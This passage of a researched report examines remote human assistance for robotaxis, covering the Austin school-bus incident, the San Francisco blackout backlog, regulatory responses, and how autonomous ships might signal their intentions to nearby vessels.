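A shore operator who takes over a ship may have several minutes to find out what is going on, but Waymo's remote assistants usually spend seconds on a request before moving on to another car. In Austin, Texas, an empty robotaxi drove past a school bus while children were boarding, after one of these short exchanges.

### The morning of 12 January 2026

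The main public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but cannot order them. Relying on video evidence, it describes the following events at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather:

1. A school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms were out on the driver's side.
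2. A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The Waymo sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same.

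Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and remain stopped. The Waymo had made the initial stop without help.

The NTSB's account of these facts, released on 3 March 2026, is preliminary and lists every aspect of the incident as still under investigation. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates the findings. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo to ask its question, but the NTSB reports only the order of events, not why the Waymo asked. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

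### The recall came before the incident

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for months. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees recalls, opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a media report of a Waymo car doing this in Atlanta.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After the update, it sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car set off again too early. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

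The January incident happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, and it looks like a different kind of failure. This time the car moved after an assistant gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention remote assistance, so the fix could have worked as intended without preventing this incident.

Other violations followed, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB had added another, from 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate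 and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Austin's buses have enforcement cameras to do this, but many other districts' buses may not.

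The overall rate is in dispute too. Waymo's safety chief told a local station that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). Koopman roughly calculated that the cars broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Both claims could be true, because human drivers also handle most encounters correctly.

A car that stops and then moves off is a particular problem for people outside it, because a child who sees it stop for the bus will reasonably expect it to wait. In another Austin incident, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, Claims Journal reports. On 30 November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because they had also failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

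### What "No" could have meant

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" would be correct if the answer to either was no. The agent might have meant that this was another kind of bus, that the lights were off and the arms folded in, or only that no signals were visible in the picture. The last would have been a good reason to keep waiting. The NTSB doesn't say whether "I can't tell" was an available answer.

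In terms of the SAT model, the wording also gave no plan, no reason for the uncertainty and no prediction of what would happen next. A fuller prompt might have stated that the car had stopped for a possible school bus, and that it had probably detected a stop arm but had no confident reading of the lights. It might also have stated that the car would pass the bus if the agent answered "No", so that the agent knew this answer amounted to permission to go.

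The screen may have shown some of this, since the NTSB has published only the text of the question. But the question was about how to classify a vehicle, and didn't mention children at the kerb or whether it was safe to pass.

In the IMPACT experiments, students rejected more bad plans when the display named what was uncertain, which gives some reason to think that a more specific prompt would help. But nobody has shown the same benefit for a remote assistant answering a car's question in a few seconds.

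### Why the answer outweighed the car's decision to stop

Companies say their vehicles have a safeguard against bad advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says the truck company's software acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's letter in the same collection says its cars will refuse unsafe paths, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

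This kind of check works when the car's sensors can detect the danger. In Austin, the way past the bus may well have been physically clear. The danger was that a child might step out, and the rule against passing exists because drivers often can't tell when a child is about to do so. The agent had also supplied a fact about the scene, rather than a path that the software could test for obstacles. If the software accepted that fact, the rule no longer applied.

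How much weight should a car give to such an answer? Let p be the software's estimate, before it asks, that the bus's signals are on. Let m be the chance that an assistant says "No" when they are on, and c the chance that an assistant says "No" when they are off. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

pm / [pm + (1 − p)c]

Suppose the software starts at 70 percent and assistants are right 98 percent of the time in both cases. A single "No" lowers the probability to about 4.5 percent. It makes sense for a reliable assistant's answer to outweigh the software's estimate like this, as long as the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. If the software had started at 99 percent, the probability after a "No" would still be about 67 percent.

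But 4.5 percent may be far too high a risk. At that level, driving on is the better choice only if passing an active school bus is less than about 21 times as bad as waiting a little longer for an inactive one. Most people would put the ratio much higher, because waiting unnecessarily delays the car by seconds, while passing an active bus could kill a child. A cautious design would therefore keep the car stopped after a single "Yes" but require more than a single "No" before it drives on. The car could ask a second assistant or wait for the bus to leave.

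These numbers are only illustrative. The NTSB has not said how confident the software was or how it combined the agent's answer with its own estimate. The software might have treated the answer as strong evidence, or as an instruction that overrode its own estimate.

### Possible reasons for the agent's mistake

Investigators haven't established why the agent answered "No". Several explanations fit the published facts, and more than one may be true.

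| Hypothesis | For and against | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor camera view | Passing vehicles may have blocked the view, and a still image can catch a flashing light while it is dark. But the stop arms were on the side of the bus nearest the Waymo. | The images the agent received |
| Delay | An old picture could show the bus before its signals came on. But typical delays are a fraction of a second, and the Waymo had already stopped for the bus. | Connection records |
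| Framing | The question combined two facts and didn't mention passing the bus. | The full screen and the agent's training |
| Time pressure | Exchanges normally last only seconds. | The agent's response time and workload that morning |
| Other drivers | Several vehicles passed the bus, which could suggest that its signals were off. | An interview with the agent |

Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and a picture that old would still have shown the stop arms. A delay long enough to hide them from the agent would probably have required a frozen or badly interrupted video feed.

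Time pressure is harder to judge. In its letter, Waymo says that the average time from request to advice, including the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds", and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. Agents may therefore get used to their answers making little difference, which could encourage them to answer quickly, though this is speculation. Employers can also reward speed directly. Motional, another robotaxi company, told the senator that it evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request.

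The most troubling explanation would be that other drivers influenced the agent, because they could have influenced the software in the same way. If both treated the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, the agent's answer would add much less independent information than assumed in the calculation above.

### What people take in from video

Laboratory studies suggest that a few seconds of video are enough for some judgements but not others. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied what people notice when nobody tells them what to look for. Ten participants watched eight videos of driving on four types of road. When each video stopped, they described aloud what they had seen, what was happening and what might happen next.

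Participants mixed observations with interpretations and predictions in their descriptions, rather than moving through Endsley's three levels of awareness in order. This is a reason to be careful with narrow questions. An assistant describing the Austin scene freely might have mentioned the children, the stop arms or the cars going past, but a yes-or-no prompt gives no opportunity to report them. The study was small and exploratory, though, and did not test how quickly or accurately people could answer a car's request.

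In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) did measure how errors changed with viewing time. They showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Errors in the number and position of the cars fell as the clips got longer, then levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Errors in speed were still falling at 20 seconds.

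The experiment tested drivers taking back control of automated cars, so it is only a rough guide to remote assistance. Seeing whether a stop arm is out should take much less than seven seconds if the picture is clear, but working out whether it is safe to pass a bus, with traffic in four lanes and children nearby, could easily take longer. An assistant who answers in a few seconds may have had enough time to check the stop arm but not to judge whether passing is safe.

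### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The incident became part of a wider dispute about remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions each. His office published its findings at the end of March.

None of the seven disclosed how often assistants intervene. Their reasons varied:

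- Waymo argued that the raw number of requests wouldn't show how well its software performs, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. It added that requests per mile had fallen.
- May Mobility called its figures confidential and said they could mislead, because companies don't measure assistance in the same way.
- Nuro said that publishing operational details could create security risks or reveal proprietary information.
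- Aurora said only that the frequency varied.
- Motional gave a breakdown without a total. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent.

Waymo has a point that a count of requests is hard to interpret on its own. A car that asks often may just be cautious, and Waymo says its cars sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed. But outsiders can't work out how often assistants make mistakes without knowing how many questions they answer. One known error could be one in a thousand similar answers or one in a million.

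The companies' figures for transmission delay also differed:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure given |

A car travelling at 35 miles per hour, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, covers about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 7.8 metres in 500. Such delays matter a great deal in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes using a picture that is already out of date. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a comparable limit for remote assistance.

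Markey's office nevertheless argues that every fraction of a second matters when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. Waymo answers that the software handles braking and evasive action itself, and that assistants aren't there to prevent imminent collisions. Aurora similarly requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's argument is stronger for a stationary car asking about a bus, because a faster reply would not correct a wrong answer.

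All seven companies also said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office says the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and the doubt is reasonable, at least for mistakes about what is in the scene. Motional wrote that it has had no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. May Mobility said that after a poorly handled session, it recreates the event in a simulation for training and counsels the agent individually. This could improve agents' judgement, but a confusing prompt would also need a redesign.

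Markey's office focused particularly on Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half its remote assistance workforce. Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The agent in this case was in Michigan, so unfamiliarity with American roads doesn't explain the mistake, though it could well cause others about school buses.

In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants. He was also preparing legislation on where they work, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting. Rules on location and delay would probably have made no difference in Austin, because the assistant was in the country and the car was stopped. Reporting rules could be more useful if they required companies to record wrong answers along with the prompt and images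 the assistant saw.

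## The San Francisco blackout: many robotaxis ask for help at once

The robotaxi in Austin got an answer when it asked for help, but the answer was wrong. Three weeks earlier, so many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco needed help on the same afternoon that the company's remote assistants fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting for help.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that crossing was safe, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The backlog delayed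 the answers. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

### What the city recorded

San Francisco's transport agency gave the city's account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it filed with a state regulator on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. The main events were:

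| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | The city sends firefighters to the substation. The first crew finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it so that other units can get in. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff call Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sends robotaxi companies an "avoid the area" message, and another at 5:37. |
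| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking Grant Avenue and a fire crew. Ten minutes later the dispatcher is still on hold. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day. |

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, they were handling about 40 percent more 911 calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a message from 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue. The hotline had failed before, during an emergency in June 2025, when getting a response also required a text from the mayor.

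Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The often repeated figure of 1,500 stalled robotaxis is therefore a count of stops, not cars. About 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, according to a Waymo spokesperson, the company's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two. The city's records show that first responders moved a car in at least four incidents, and the city thinks its staff were too busy to record them all. The city also acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Waymo's data on where each car stopped and for how long would help, but the company treats it as confidential.

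### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how long each one took, so these numbers are illustrative. If 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars are driving through the blackout and each needs an answer every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute.

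The growth then slows, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Assistants who clear 140 requests a minute can keep 700 cars moving, so the backlog levels off once the other 300 are standing still. In general, for N cars, S assistants, a handling time h and an average driving time T between requests, the average stop during an overload lasts

Nh/S − T

Here that is 1,000 × 0.5/70 − 5, or just over two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stop in Waymo's figures. If stopped cars block the streets and moving cars therefore need help every two minutes instead of every five, the assistants can keep only 280 cars moving, and each stop lasts more than five minutes.

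The real figures suggest that Waymo's problem was more than a shortage of people. If the software had asked for confirmation at all 7,000 dark signals, and all the crossings took place between 2:18 and 5:55 p.m., requests would have averaged about 32 a minute. At that rate, 70 assistants would have fallen behind only if each request took more than about two minutes. Perhaps the requests came in bursts or took much longer than usual, or cars needed help with traffic jams as well as signals. Waymo may also have had fewer assistants available, since the figure of 70 dates from two months later and covers every city it serves.

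Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He wrote that he had seen companies in the industry use poor systems for ranking, queuing and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also considered whether wireless connections had failed or the cars had rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's account mentions only the spike in requests and the backlog.

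### How many cars for each assistant?

If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, as in the example, the about 70 assistants Waymo had on duty in February 2026 could serve its 3,000 cars as long as each car needed help less than about once every 21 minutes.

The fleet has grown since then. Rivers gives a figure of 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, and DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The February staffing figure appears to be the latest Waymo has published, so the table shows what would happen if staffing stayed the same and how many assistants would keep the ratio of vehicles to assistants constant.

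| Date | Cars | Cars per assistant, with 70 on duty | Assistants needed for 43 cars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 43 | 70 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 64 | 105 |
| End of 2027 (planned) | 20,000 | 286 | 467 |

Waymo will presumably hire more assistants, but a rise in the number of cars per assistant would not necessarily be dangerous. If better software halved the number of requests per car, the same staff could serve twice as many cars. In an emergency, the danger depends on how many requests arrive at the peak and how quickly the company can add staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management said that the company analyses demand and can add assistants to match. But his colleague couldn't say how many extra people it had hired to handle surges, KQED reported.

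### Why one event can overwhelm the whole system

On an ordinary day, the cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated. One car may be stuck behind a badly parked van while another, miles away, has reached a burst water pipe. If such requests arrive independently at an average of 100 a minute, the standard deviation is √100, or 10, so the number in any minute will usually be between 80 and 120. A team that can handle 140 requests a minute will almost never fall behind.

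A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask for help at the same time, so a company can't predict the peak from the ordinary variation in requests. Growth can hide this weakness because independent requests vary less, relative to their average number, in a larger fleet. The company can therefore run with proportionally less spare capacity on normal days, which leaves it with less in reserve when one event affects every car in a city.

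Smith noticed in images from the blackout that robotaxis were also blocking each other, and pointed out that clearing them may require freeing particular cars first. An assistant who answers the fifth car in a line can't get it moving while the car at the front is still waiting. A system that treats each car separately can't take this into account.

The telephone hotline, the fallback for a car that could not get help, was overloaded too when more people needed it. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers to first responders, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

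### Fewer questions, shared answers and priorities

Waymo's main response was to reduce the number of requests. It said it was updating the software to give cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when the fleet was smaller. In the example, halving the number of requests would bring it to 100 a minute, which 70 assistants could handle.

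The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that many of the checks were unnecessary. But assistants had presumably confirmed some of those crossings, so the total doesn't show how well the cars would have managed alone. Police also directed traffic by hand at some dark intersections that evening, so the cars couldn't always treat them as four-way stops. A more decisive car could drive on when an officer wants it to wait.

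Cars could also share answers. If 20 cars are approaching the same dark signal, one confirmation that it is out could replace 20. This works for facts that last, such as a power failure, but an assistant's judgement that the way is clear may be out of date within seconds. Sharing could also spread mistakes: one car acted on the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, and every Waymo that came down the street could have done the same if that answer had been shared. Shared answers would therefore need an expiry time, and a car whose sensors contradicted one should be able to request a new answer.

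Priority rules could change which cars wait for help, though not how many. A car in front of a fire engine should get help before one on a quiet side street, and a car at the head of a line before those behind it. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a triage system. To use it well, the company has to know where the emergencies are. The city's "avoid the area" messages contain this information, but a Waymo blocked Grant Avenue after two of them. The fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect the messages directly to its software, but its representative wouldn't commit to this at the hearing.

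Taking cars off the road early would also help. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. He blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. In the example, removing 300 of the 1,000 cars at the start would bring demand down to the 140 requests a minute that the assistants can clear. Once the streets are jammed, cars can't get through to parking spaces. This may be partly why most reports reached the city after Waymo had suspended its service.

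Smith wants the industry's technical standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, would then fall short of the level of automation that Waymo claims. A slow answer would still delay the passenger, but the waiting car would be less likely to block an ambulance.

### What firefighters could not tell from a stopped car

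A fire crew behind a stopped Waymo had to choose between waiting, finding another route and getting out to move it, without knowing what the car was waiting for or how long it would take. Most of the stops ended without a retrieval, but the crew couldn't tell whether this one would.

The city's filing describes what firefighters do when a driverless car is in their way:

1. They walk up to the car and try to direct it with hand signals.
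2. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone.
3. The company's staff try to reposition the car remotely.
4. If the staff can't, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive the car away.

Every step after hand signals requires reaching someone at the company, and even then remote staff may be able to do little. Some US staff can move a stopped Waymo, but only out of a traffic lane and at 2 miles per hour, and as of February 2026 they had never done so outside training, according to The Star. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, told the hearing that the city's responders had become "default roadside assistance".

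A robotaxi blocking the way can be moved much faster when someone answers, as a case in Austin on 1 March 2026 shows. A Waymo was blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive into a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. That is far shorter than the 40-minute delay in San Francisco, but it is still a long time for a gunshot victim, and moving the car took an officer away from the scene.

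Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have situation awareness of the vehicle. Each car must also have a two-way voice link. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes these rules. But answering a call doesn't move a car, and a company that meets the 30-second limit in normal conditions could still miss it in a blackout. The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and joint exercises to test them.

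The new rules also require companies to report "immobilizations", including whether several cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. By that definition, companies could leave out about 1,530 of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco, even though a two-minute stop in front of a fire engine can matter as much as one that ends in a tow.

### The regulator's demand in July 2026

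Federal officials came to see these incidents as a pattern. In an open letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote that driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the argument that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". He said the agency would schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

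The letter set no technical standard or specific penalty. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation into the problem, though it often does in similar cases. According to Axios, companies could comply by improving the technology or by employing more remote staff who can quickly get a car out of the way. San Francisco's experience is a reason to prefer improving the technology where possible, because remote staff are hardest to reach in the largest emergencies.

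Morrison has also promised rules. NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, and tests to measure them, before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison said that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive robotaxis away.

### Closed lanes and a police roadblock

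In November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Highway 280, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from California freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Until the rules changed in April, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit.

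Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. It was its second freeway pause of the year in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

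Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, and later reports say they cover the entire fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts 11 incidents in the recall documents, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix, so it keeps the cars off freeways for now.

The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

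### The car has to understand people too

Better displays for remote assistants would not have prevented that collision if the car never asked for help. For a person and a car to share an understanding of an intersection, the car also has to interpret the person correctly. Endsley defined her three levels of situation awareness for people, but they are also useful for describing this task. The software has to detect the officer, recognise that her raised hand means "stop until I tell you otherwise", and predict that she will still be there when a lorry passes between them. A car that treats the instruction as over once it can't see her has done only part of this.

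The roadblock on Highway 280 required even more interpretation. In a "traffic break", a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back, often so that a crew can clear something from the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that he was confused when he first saw one after moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. He had to infer what to do from the officers' movements, without a sign or signal. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. Hogan concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following.

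Companies can't solve this by having cars obey anyone who waves, because the software has to determine who is giving an instruction, whether it applies to this car and when it ends. Hogan asks what should happen if the person directing a car through a red light isn't a police officer. In 2023, activists in San Francisco exploited the cars' caution by putting traffic cones on robotaxis' bonnets to immobilise them.

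A car that isn't sure what an officer's gesture means can ask a remote assistant, but in a blackout officers may be directing traffic at many dark intersections, and each unfamiliar gesture could add another request to the queue. The officer also needs to know whether the car has understood her. The tests NHTSA is planning could examine both sides of this exchange by having an officer stop a car, hiding her from its sensors for a few seconds, and then asking her what she thinks it will do next.

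## How an autonomous ship could tell nearby ships what it will do

Like a police officer directing a driverless car by hand, a ship's officer with an unmanned vessel ahead has to work out whether it has understood her. The two ships, though, may be miles apart and need several minutes to get clear of each other. *Is COLREG enough?* (2017) points out that unmanned ships would seldom meet other traffic in mid-ocean but would meet it all the time on short coastal routes. In *The Future of MASS* (2024), IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, expects conventional and autonomous ships to share the water for the foreseeable future.

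### Should the ship announce itself?

Thomas Porathe, who designed the alarm display for shore control rooms, asked in several 2019 papers whether an autonomous ship should signal that it is steering itself or "remain anonymous, just as any other ship" (*Interaction Between Manned and Autonomous Ships*, 2019).

In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe (2019) thinks an autonomous ship should tell nearby ships that a computer is steering it. His main reason is that software may not steer as a person would. It could track every ship over a wide area, predict a close encounter hours before a human navigator would, and turn for a reason that nobody nearby can see. An officer who knows that a computer is steering will be less surprised by such a turn. Porathe also hopes that officers could learn how autonomous ships behave if these ships always follow the COLREGs,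 whereas with a crewed ship they must always allow for mistakes and violations.

He admits that even a ship that always follows the rules would not be fully predictable. In fog, for example, a different rule applies and both ships have to keep clear, but the COLREGs don't define how poor the visibility must be for that rule to apply. If the autonomous ship's software assesses the visibility differently from the officer on the other ship, the two ships may follow different rules.

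Porathe's position is also in some tension with his wish for the software to behave in a humanlike way. The more humanlike it becomes, the less other officers need to know who or what is steering. The signal would be most useful in the early years, while the software still does things people don't expect.

A simple label may not give an officer much information. Shipping Australia (2026) argues that the important distinction when describing operations under the new IMO code is whether each function is remote, autonomous or manned. A ship might steer itself while a person ashore answers the radio. An officer on another ship who saw only the label "autonomous" would not know whether it was worth calling.

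A more serious objection, which Porathe doesn't discuss, is that others may take advantage of a ship they know will yield. Suppose an officer who should give way can either turn now, at a cost d, or hold course and hope that the other ship moves instead. If it doesn't, the officer must make an emergency turn at a much higher cost K. If q is the probability that the other ship yields, holding course has the lower expected cost when (1 − q)K < d, or

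q > 1 − d/K

If turning would delay the ship by five minutes and an emergency would be as bad as a 100-minute delay, holding course is the better choice only if the officer is more than 95 percent sure that the other ship will yield. Few officers could be that sure about an unfamiliar ship. A signal that effectively meant "this ship will always avoid a collision" could make them sure enough.

Under the COLREGs, an officer who should give way can already force an autonomous ship to move by holding course, because the stand-on ship must eventually act if the other doesn't. But that officer would still be breaking the rules, and the autonomous ship's recordings could prove it. Hiding that a ship has no crew might not protect it for long, since ships broadcast their names and local crews would soon know which ones were autonomous.

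It is unknown how often other ships would exploit an autonomous ship's caution. Activists in San Francisco used traffic cones to exploit the caution of robotaxis. Porathe mentions a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark whose crew kept out of other ships' way because the ferry was so manoeuvrable, but he doesn't say whether those ships then stopped giving way to it.

### Rules without numbers

The COLREGs require a give-way ship to take "early and substantial action", but Porathe (2019) points out in *Safety of autonomous shipping* that they don't say how many miles away is early or how many degrees is substantial. The rules also let the stand-on ship act "as soon as it becomes apparent" that the other ship is not giving way, but they don't define when that is.

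Two ships can therefore both follow the rules and still misunderstand each other. In the earlier crossing example, the ships close at 15 knots. If the give-way ship's software starts its turn when they are 4 miles apart, but the officer on the other ship expects a turn by 5 miles, the officer will see a ship that seems to be failing to give way for about four minutes. If the officer loses patience and turns just as the give-way ship does, the two manoeuvres may cancel each other out.

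Ships can collide when one crew misreads what another ship intends to do, as happened in the English Channel in 1972. The ferry *St. Germain*, bound from Dunkirk to Dover, was turning slowly to port because its captain meant to go south-west, outside the main traffic lanes, and cross them later. The pilot of the bulk carrier *Adarte* recognised the Dover ferry on radar and assumed that it would cross ahead of him. He gave way with a series of small turns to starboard. Nobody on the ferry noticed, and it kept turning until the ships collided. The ferry sank, and several passengers died.

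The pilot had misread the ferry's plan, and his turns were too small to reveal his own. At 12 knots, a ship that has turned 5 degrees moves only about 32 metres to the side in a minute, which is hard to notice from miles away. After a 45-degree turn, it moves about 260 metres. An officer on the other ship also sees its shape change and, at night, may see different lights. A large, early turn therefore avoids the collision and shows the other officer that the ship is avoiding it.

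Even a large turn can confuse officers on other ships if it comes before they have noticed a problem, a risk that *Your friendly and communicative MASS* (2021) also raises. Developers may sometimes have to make the ship delay a manoeuvre until those officers can see the reason for it.

Porathe opposes adding specific distances and angles to the COLREGs, although they would help programmers. The list would be very long and still miss some situations, and Porathe and Rødseth (2019) warn that rules written for machines may become harder for people to read. Porathe would rather have the software learn what "early" means in each area from records of how ships there behave. The software could start from the advice of the Nautical Institute, a professional body, that navigators aim to pass no closer than 2 miles from other ships in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters.

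A drawback of learning from local traffic is that local crews don't always follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs). *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022) cites a study of ferries near Ålesund in Norway, in which a significant number of evasive manoeuvres broke these rules. An autonomous ship that copied these manoeuvres would be predictable to the ferry crews but might surprise the crew of a visiting ship.

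### Lights, radio and data

Movement can't show everything, so researchers have proposed several other channels.

| Channel | What it can carry | Who receives it | Delays and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of course or speed | That the ship is acting, and in which direction | Anyone watching by eye or radar | Takes time to become obvious, and doesn't show the next move |
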